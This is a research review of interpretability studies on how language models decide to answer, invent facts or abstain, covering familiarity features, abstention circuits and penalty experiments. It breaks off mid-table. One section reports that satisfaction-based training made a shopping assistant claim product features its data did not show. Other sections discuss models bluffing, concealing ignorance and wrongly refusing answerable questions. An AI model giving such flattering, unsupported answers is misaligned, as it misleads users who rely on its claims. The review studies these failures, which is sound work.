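Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a second network that approximates Haiku using 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a single prompt. The tracing only yields a hypothesis, so they tested it by turning features up or down in Haiku itself and watching the output.

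One of their prompts concerns Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise. When they gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with nothing to mark a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology. Features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so Haiku abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the push towards abstaining, and they too seem to activate whenever a name appears.

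Michael Jordan's name has the opposite effect. Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

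The circuit could also explain how Haiku invents some answers. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. It seems that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although Haiku couldn't recall any of his papers.

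This explanation of the error rests on very few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes. To get interesting effects, they had to push the features far beyond their natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features failed to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

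### Sorting names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already looked for such features more systematically in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known to a model if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between, and accepted that lucky guesses and lapses of recall would put some names in the wrong group.

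They then ran sparse autoencoders on the activations at the last piece of each name. For every feature, they worked out how often it was active on known names and how often on unknown ones. The separation score of a "known" feature is

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

and for an "unknown" feature the subtraction runs the other way. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, took the lowest of the four, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. Suppose that one feature scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs, and another scores 0.6 on everything. The rule picks the second, because it responds to familiarity in general. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of ordinary text.

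The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", on a film called "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" feature was active on the real names. The team also tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma, the "unknown" feature was active on 53% of them and the "known" feature on 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 76% and 13%. The features therefore carry information about new names, but Gemma's "unknown" feature was inactive on almost half of the new songs.

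The features do not seem to register only how predictable the letters of a name are, even though famous names are easier to complete. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between a feature's activity and the predictability of the word it was active on.

For the steering experiment, the researchers switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, it refused some of them. Adding the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them, for every type of name, while adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell a great deal when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction. As a control, they also steered with randomly chosen features. The asymmetry between the "known" and "unknown" features was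 stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

Haiku showed the opposite asymmetry: the "known" features readily produced a made-up answer, but the "unknown name" features couldn't produce a refusal about Jordan. Familiarity affected abstention in both studies, but the effective signal differed, so someone who had read only one study would have predicted the results of the other's interventions badly.

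The effect also depends on the strength of the steering. The team asked the smaller Gemma where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, a question it couldn't answer correctly. Without steering, it answered "Berlin". As the team increased the "unknown" feature, the answer changed first to just "Germany", then to a statement that the model had no access to such information, and later to one that it could find nothing about the player. At a strength of 500, within the range the team used for the main experiment, it replied that Barnhorst was a professional soccer player. At the highest strengths, its replies became garbled.

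Certain components of Gemma's network, called attention heads, copy facts associated with a name to the place where the model writes its answer. Steering the model by adding the "unknown" feature also made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was famous. An error in this feature could therefore make it harder for the model to retrieve a fact it has, as well as trigger an unnecessary apology.

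The autoencoders had learned their features from the base version of Gemma 2, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training connected refusals to a familiarity signal that pretraining had already produced. Haiku's two responses about Batkin, one about pickleball and the other an apology, fit this account.

### Familiarity by degrees

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity along a scale. Comparing only known and unknown names makes it look all-or-nothing. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), used famous, obscure and invented Polish names. The newer one used 240 invented names and the names of 1,200 real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread over ten levels of popularity by Polish Wikipedia page views. Brzezinka asked twelve models to say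 in one sentence who or what each was, and applied a linear probe to the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

In all four families of models, the probe separated real names from invented ones. Whether it also tracked popularity depended on training. In the largest Bielik model, trained mainly for Polish, the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views was 0.57 (1 would mean identical order). In the multilingual Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, it was about 0.1. Continued training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Bielik's accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% for the least popular names to 68% for the most popular.

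Only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer, so Brzezinka studied refusals there, using 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Gemma refused a few of the well-known athletes, mostly those its activations marked as less familiar. In this group, a familiarity measure separated refused from answered names with an AUROC of 0.955. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, so familiarity was little help in predicting which of those names Gemma would answer.

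Brzezinka then computed a familiarity direction, the average difference between the activations for known and unfamiliar names, and added or subtracted it while Gemma wrote.

| Athletes | Refused, no steering | Refused, steered towards "familiar" | Refused, steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

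Here steering could both cause and remove refusals. Once Gemma no longer refused, it made up fluent biographies for the obscure and invented athletes. Steering with random directions of the same strength never caused a refusal and mostly garbled the text. In Gemma 2, by contrast, adding a "known" feature had little effect. The difference may come from the models or from the method, since an average difference between groups can combine many features and Ferrando and colleagues added just one.

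A second direction, which Brzezinka computed from refused and answered questions, lay in a later layer and was nearly perpendicular to the first (cosine −0.14). Pushing against it cut refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing along it had no effect for well-known ones. This suggests that Gemma represents a name's familiarity separately from whether to abstain. It doesn't prove that familiarity normally determines whether Gemma abstains, because Brzezinka steered at every word of the answer, whereas Gemma would ordinarily compute the name's familiarity while processing the question. Brzezinka also used the same 126 athletes to find and test the familiarity direction.

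Gemma's refusals also depended on whether the question was about a person or a city. In the larger set of names, it refused 52 to 64% of questions about real people and 3% of questions about real cities. A forecaster who knew only how familiar each name was would have missed this difference. Brzezinka attributes it to special caution about biographies.

### Models that answer by default

The three other families in Brzezinka's study had the familiarity signal but didn't use it. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing once, including 400 about people and places that don't exist. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split. Some models often answered "unknown" for obscure people and almost never for famous ones, as we would expect from the circuit in Haiku, while others always produced a confident biography.

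In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked inside a model of the second kind, Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked it 784 factual questions, 488 of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 30% correctly, refused 19% and got 51% wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about the later events. Of its answers to the 296 questions about earlier facts, 156 were wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

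Nearly all of the refusals opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, and Kazei found a feature that promotes the opening word "As". By strengthening it, Kazei could make the model begin all 30 of its formerly wrong answers with "As", but only about a third of these became full refusals. In the rest, the model still answered. Pushing against the refusal direction turned most refusals into false answers and barely affected correct answers. Kazei searched the same dictionary of features for one that marked confabulation and found none.

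So this model answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it, apparently a recent date in the question, which is the reverse of Haiku. Kazei suspects that post-training causes the difference. The small model that abstained most, Llama 3.2 3B, refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it didn't get right, and one stage of Meta's training taught the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. Comparing a few models can't establish that post-training is the cause, but it does mean that a forecaster needs to know how developers trained a model before using the circuit to predict its errors.

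### Where inventions should be most common

The two defaults lead to different forecasts. If we assume that a model without the right fact either abstains or says something false, then

P(invention) = P(fact missing) × P(answers, given that the fact is missing)

As a name becomes more familiar, the first factor falls. If familiarity switches off a default refusal, the second factor rises. The figures below are made up to illustrate the result.

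| Name | Fact missing | Answers when it is missing | Inventions, refusal by default | Inventions, model never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 98% | 5% | 5% | 98% |
| Half-familiar | 60% | 70% | 42% | 60% |
| Famous | 10% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

With a default refusal, inventions are most common for half-familiar names. Without one, they simply become rarer as names become better known.

The evidence fits the low rate for unfamiliar names, at least in a model that readily abstains. In *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 2.28% of one group of made-up names as real. Nobody has yet shown the peak for half-known names in the same way. Ferrando and colleagues discarded those names, and the best example from Haiku is the single question about Karpathy.

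Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave models sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a format that leaves little room for refusal. They sorted the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed a lot, the answer relied on associations with the name, as when a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, where he made his career. If the predictions changed little, the model was more or less guessing a city.

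In LLaMA-3-8B, 95% of the answers about the least popular subjects were wrong, and almost all of these wrong answers were guesses. For the most popular subjects, 48% of the answers were wrong (34% were guesses and 14% were associations). We would expect this steady fall if no default refusal is at work.

Cheang and colleagues then used examples of the model's guesses to train it to refuse. It learned to refuse 82% of new guesses but only 28% of wrong associations. If those rates held at every level of popularity, inventions would drop from 95% to about 18% for the least popular subjects and from 48% to about 16% for the most popular. The training would therefore remove far more inventions about obscure names than about famous ones, as the circuit suggests, but leave nearly equal rates for both. This estimate doesn't cover subjects of intermediate popularity.

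The circuit should also cause wrongful refusals, in which a model refuses a question it could answer because the name looks unfamiliar. After refusal training, LLaMA-3-8B declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Gemma-4's refusals to answer questions about well-known athletes are weaker evidence, because Gemma may have little information about an athlete who is famous in Poland.

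Neither forecast covers what the model will invent. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40 to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the true answer, as Haiku's answer about the ImageNet paper did. To tell whether fame drew the models to those answers, we would need to know how often this would happen by chance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) makes this comparison for questions that asked models to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45 to 57% of those that the models got wrong. Specific associations, such as one between a scientist and a prize or a field, misled the models more than fame did. It is therefore best to use familiarity to predict whether a model will answer, and associations to predict what it will say.

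### Hiding ignorance or mistaking recognition for knowledge

If we suppose that the model wants to cover its ignorance, then on the face of it we would expect an invented paper for Batson as much as for Karpathy, because the invention would hide a gap in both cases. We could add that it is more embarrassing to know nothing about a famous researcher, or that bluffs are more convincing when one knows a little. With either addition we would expect errors to peak at half-familiar names, but both are easier to think of once the result is known.

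Wrongful refusals are harder to explain by motive. A speaker who wants to look knowledgeable has no reason to deny knowing a fact it knows. A wish to please doesn't explain these refusals either, since users want an answer whichever name they ask about.

The intentional stance can also explain the errors by attributing a false belief. On this account, Haiku wanted to answer truthfully about Karpathy but wrongly believed it knew a paper because it recognised the name. The same account predicts an honest "I don't know" for Batson and a wrongful refusal whenever a name seems less familiar than it should. It also makes sense of the steering experiments. If adding the familiarity direction makes Gemma-4 "think" it knows an athlete, Gemma will write a biography without any change in what it wants, and the explanation requires only the ordinary goal of answering when it can.

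People make this mistake too. Psychologists call the sense of knowing an answer before retrieving it the "feeling of knowing". *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which tests language models for something similar, treats this feeling as a judgement about how familiar the cue is. The feeling can be right even when recall fails. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can sometimes verify an answer they can't produce, much as people recognise a name they couldn't recall. A model that answers wrongly because a name is familiar may therefore have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

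If a model judges what it knows from cues, teaching it new facts may not correct that judgement. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking seven models whether they could answer questions correctly and comparing the replies with their actual answers. After training on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39 to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance. Training the models directly on the judgement repaired it.

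Some models became more likely to say that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right, and others to say that they could answer questions they got wrong. A wish to hide ignorance would explain only the second kind of error, whereas an outdated belief explains both, although Fu and colleagues don't claim that the models form their judgements as people do.

For a user who can't look inside the model, "it mistakes recognition for knowledge" is a useful rule. It implies that minor details about well-known people deserve the most suspicion, and applying it takes only a rough idea of how well known someone is. In the cases about Karpathy, Batson and Jordan, it predicts the model's behavior as well as the circuit does. But a user couldn't tell from either the rule or the circuit that Qwen3-1.7B abstained only on questions about recent events, that Gemma-4 is cautious about people but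 not about cities, or that models are more likely to invent a constellation for a made-up star than a chief executive for a made-up company.

Under the belief-based account, a motive might still matter in one way, by affecting how familiar a name must be before the model answers. Post-training may have fixed that threshold as a habit, or the model may adjust it according to how serious a wrong answer would be. Measuring familiarity can't distinguish these two possibilities, but changing the stakes while keeping the name the same could.

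## Answering despite internal signs of ignorance

A model can only cover up its ignorance if it represents that ignorance internally. Known-entity features track whether a name is familiar, but a question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is famous, for example because the passage it refers to leaves out the relevant fact. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated whether models detect such questions and why they often answer them anyway.

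The study tested ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on three sets of questions. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine several documents, one of which may be missing. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer definitively.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. Their margin for a question x is

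Δ(x) = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin tended to be higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones in all 30 combinations of model and question set. It would have been about the same for both if the models registered nothing. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913, with a mean of 0.811. But the margin was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

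These two figures alone don't establish Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the models have the information but fail to act on it. With an AUROC of 0.811, any cut-off will misclassify some questions, and the 27% may be the questions for which the signal was weak. The models also made the opposite mistake, abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions. Decomposing the margin provides better evidence.

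Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately a sum,

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the components' contributions and κ collects the remaining terms. A positive contribution favours answering, and a negative one favours abstaining.

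To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate that could let through all, some or none of its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. Most gates followed the pressure. The components whose gates did not, a median of 5.2%, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. They labelled a component as promoting commitment if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed shut under pressure to open.

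The timing was similar across models. Over the first 80% of the layers, contributions in favour of answering built up even on unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline. The total for those questions dropped sharply only in the last layers. When the drop was too small, the model answered. On one KUQ question, for example, late contributions lowered a small Qwen model's margin in favour of answering, but only to +3.25.

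The labels for the two kinds of component are less certain than the timing. Doubling or tripling the output of the abstention components made models abstain more, and amplifying the commitment components made them answer more, as the labels imply. But removing the commitment components, which should have made models abstain more, turned far more abstentions into answers (31.7%) than answers into abstentions (3.4%), and lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17. This makes sense because training keeps a gate open if its component helps separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Some of the "commitment" components therefore seem to carry much of the signal that a question is unanswerable.

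Amplifying the abstention components made the models abstain more often, but it did not make them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In the test data, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

The researchers trained a small network to decide whether the model should answer, using the contributions of the circuit's components. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and reduced wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. A network using the same number of components from outside the circuit got only about 69% right, so the information was concentrated in the circuit. The circuit-based network also gained 6.9 points on two sets of questions not used in its training.

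This is the best evidence that models encode more about unanswerability than their answers reflect. But the policy learned from questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable, and the model itself may have no way to weight the contributions as well. The experiments also don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Adam Kalai's birthday is.

### Why a decodable signal may go unused

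Suppose, as a made-up example, that two of a model's activations are

a = s + n and b = n

where s is 1 for unanswerable questions and 0 for all others, and n is some unrelated variation, such as the length of the question. A probe can detect unanswerable questions perfectly by computing a − b, which equals s. But b by itself says nothing about whether a question is answerable. Someone who steers the model along the probe's direction, by raising a and lowering b, changes b for no good reason. And the probe would work just as well if no later layer ever read either number.

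Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in practice. They built a series of directions that ran from the best detector, which corrects for unrelated variation as a − b does, to the plain average difference between two groups of texts. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The properties tested were truthfulness and positive or negative sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the direction that detected the property best was not the one that changed the output most. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, report an extreme case. A model that had been told to withhold the right option never gave it, but a linear probe recovered it from the model every time.

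One remedy is to choose a direction by its effects. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) selects the candidate direction that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable". In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a direction for missing evidence that was computed on one dataset changed how often a vision-language model abstained on another. Such signals can influence abstention, at least when researchers artificially strengthen them.

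Models also seem to use their confidence when answering normally, provided they can easily abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. It got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning to be careful. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. When that confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

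Kumaran and colleagues could also steer confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't cleanly isolate confidence. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only slightly. The direction may therefore contain the preference for answering as well as the confidence behind it. Some models also rarely abstain when given the option. Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

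Steering a model towards abstention works far better on wrong answers it gives inconsistently than on those it repeats. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed, and took one main answer and five random samples for each. When a wrong main answer appeared in no more than two of the samples, steering towards "unknown" raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points. The rate rose by only 2 to 5 points when the same wrong answer appeared in at least four samples and no sample was right.

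### Errors made with certainty

A model that repeats a wrong answer may have learned a falsehood. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues excluded such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and still found confident errors on questions that the models could answer correctly.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, each question six times and counted the answer as known if all six replies were right. The models knew the answers to about two thirds of one set of trivia questions. The researchers then asked the known questions again with a harmless change to the prompt, such as a chatty request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models now got 3 to 14% of them wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it said the Arctic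 fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

The researchers measured the models' certainty using metrics such as the probability of the answer's first token, and set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43% of the errors on known questions were made with certainty above this threshold. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges suggests that a model makes a confident error on roughly 0.3 to 6% of the questions it knows.

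A wish to hide ignorance can't explain these errors, because the model has the fact and its output shows no doubt. One prompt even gave an excuse for bluffing, describing a student who only needed to pass a test and saying that guessing was better than leaving a blank. The error rate was less than 3 points higher than with prompts that demanded accuracy, and some of that difference may be due to spelling mistakes the researchers deliberately put in the prompt.

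A model's activations may contain signs of an error even when it assigns high probability to the tokens it outputs. Probes that read the activations caught more of the confident errors than methods based on output certainty, though they still missed some.

Probes are much worse at detecting errors that draw on a real association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, than at detecting guesses. Cheang and colleagues tested both kinds of error in LLaMA-3-8B. Probes distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the figure for errors by association was only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer did no better than chance at detecting errors by association, which made up 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers (16%). Cheang and colleagues infer that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether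 what it recalls is true. If so, a model that recalls the wrong city is not answering despite an internal sign of ignorance, because it has no such sign.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by rewording the question, changing the instructions and varying the amount of randomness, without looking inside the model. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. If no version gets the right answer, they call the error expressed uncertainty when the model expresses doubt at least once, and a confabulation when it never does, which is a narrower use of that word than usual.

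| Kind of wrong answer | Instructions only to answer | One instruction also invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. In almost two thirds of the errors, the model had access to the fact, so the problem was retrieval or wording rather than missing knowledge. In the remaining third, a single invitation to admit ignorance eliminated most of the confabulations. That suggests the models had an internal sign that the fact was missing but answered anyway without the invitation. But the test is lenient, because one "I don't know" among many versions of a question moves that question to the last row, even if the model confidently repeated its false answer in all the others.

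On average, seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining 4%. Kim and colleagues found that methods using the model's internal states detected confabulations better than methods using the uncertainty expressed in its words.

### Concealment, indifference or a failure of control

In some errors, the model answers despite some internal sign that it should abstain. One could call this concealment. A model that hides its ignorance would use that sign as a reason to produce something convincing, and it should admit ignorance when doing so would make it look better than answering.

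A second reading is that the model is indifferent to the truth. In the essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for its truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguished soft bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, from hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about what the speaker is doing and so comes close to concealment. If a model is only indifferent, its answers should be unrelated to its internal confidence, and changing that confidence should not affect whether it answers.

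Nguyen and colleagues prefer a third reading, a failure of control, in which the internal warning pushes the model toward abstaining, but too weakly or too late. This reading predicts that the model will abstain more often when the warning is stronger, that it will sometimes abstain when it could have answered correctly as well as answer when it should have abstained, and that an outside system using the same signals could make better decisions.

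The results on ordinary factual questions fit the third reading best. The margin was lower for unanswerable questions in every model, and GPT-4o abstained more when it was less confident, both of which are hard to reconcile with complete indifference. Concealment doesn't explain why models abstained on about a third of the answerable questions, or why they wrongly refused questions about familiar names. It could explain why inviting models to say "I don't know" had such a large effect, but the invitation could also have been enough to make them act on a weak warning. None of these experiments varied the penalty for a wrong answer, so they didn't test concealment's most distinctive prediction.

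Training can change which reading fits. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured indifference by comparing what a model claims with what it seems to believe. For each statement, p is the probability it gives to the statement when asked in a multiple-choice format, and y is 1 if it asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

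where r is the correlation between the two. An honest model has a correlation near +1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. An honest mistake also scores low, because the model asserts what it believes.

The researchers applied the index to Llama models acting as shopping assistants. A user asked for a feature, and the assistant's product data showed that the cheapest item had the feature, showed that the item lacked it, or didn't include this information. The researchers compared each model before and after further training on ratings of immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

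| Product data | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row shows as direct a case of covering ignorance as anyone has measured, because the assistant could see that the information was missing. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

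A rise in the index doesn't fully justify the word "indifference", however, because the index can also rise when a model needs less belief before it asserts a statement. Say a model believes four statements to degrees of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.05. If its threshold drops and it asserts the first three, the index is 0.27, although it still asserts the statements it believes most.

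The shopping results look like a mixture of the two, with the lower threshold accounting for most of the change. On the logit scale, which makes shifts from different starting points comparable, the claim rates rose by 1.8 to 3.0 units in the three rows. The gap between "feature present" and "feature absent" shrank only from 4.0 to 3.0 units, so the trained assistant was still much more likely to claim a feature that existed than one that didn't.

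A person could have predicted the direction of the change in every row by assuming that the trained assistant wanted satisfied customers, or by knowing only which answers earned high ratings. Either is more useful for predicting this assistant's errors than knowing that the model had an internal sign that information was missing, because training had changed how much evidence the assistant needed to say yes.

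## Stated penalties for wrong answers: do models bluff like exam candidates?

If the shopping assistant was bluffing when it claimed features that its product data didn't mention, a user should be able to make it more cautious just by telling it that wrong answers carry a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to exam candidates, who guess when a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. They argue that most tests of language models are marked this way, so the models are "always in exam mode".

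### Rewarded for guessing, or guessing for the reward

Comparing models to bluffing exam candidates involves two claims. The training claim is that developers trained and selected models in ways that rewarded guessing. The bluffing claim is that a model guesses now because guessing is to its advantage.

Decent evidence supports the training claim. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and a blank score zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank, whatever the candidate believes. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". Even there, such a reply might get 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply containing factual errors might get 5 or 6. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right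 and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

These are facts about benchmarks, and their effect on training is an inference: developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, so whatever the benchmarks reward tends to spread. The pressure to guess isn't overwhelming, since GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions.

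If models bluff like exam candidates, they should abstain more when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, which we can test within a single conversation. Students leave more blanks when an invigilator announces that wrong answers will lose marks, even though their knowledge hasn't changed. A habit of guessing formed over many unpenalised tests needn't change in response to such an announcement. If models don't abstain more, the bluffing claim is hard to defend. If they do, that doesn't prove they were bluffing, because they might simply be following an instruction to be careful.

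### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If c is the candidate's probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

c > λ/(1 + λ)

The table gives the threshold for several penalties, and the expected score for a candidate who is 80% sure of the answer.

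| Penalty λ | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 100 | about 99% | −19.2 |

In the last row, the candidate has a 0.8 chance of gaining 1 point and a 0.2 chance of losing 100, so the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 20 = −19.2. The threshold is 100/101, or about 0.99.

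Kalai and colleagues mostly use an equivalent version in which a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, a fraction of a point. Answering is then the best choice when c is above t, and setting t = λ/(1 + λ) leads to the same decisions as a penalty of λ. For example, a penalty of 3 leads to the same decisions as 75% credit for a blank.

The rule also predicts how much abstention should rise, given the model's confidence. If its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the model should abstain on half the questions at λ = 1 and on nine tenths at λ = 9. A model that is always certain should never abstain, however often it is wrong, and its wrong answers wouldn't count as bluffing. A good test therefore has to measure confidence as well as abstention.

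### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran such a test, called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from three sets: school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields. Each prompt allowed the model to abstain and stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied between 0.1 and 100. They also asked for the model's confidence.

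As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rate hardly changed. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, so rising confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. The results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, show how much this lowered their scores. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would get 0.

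| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
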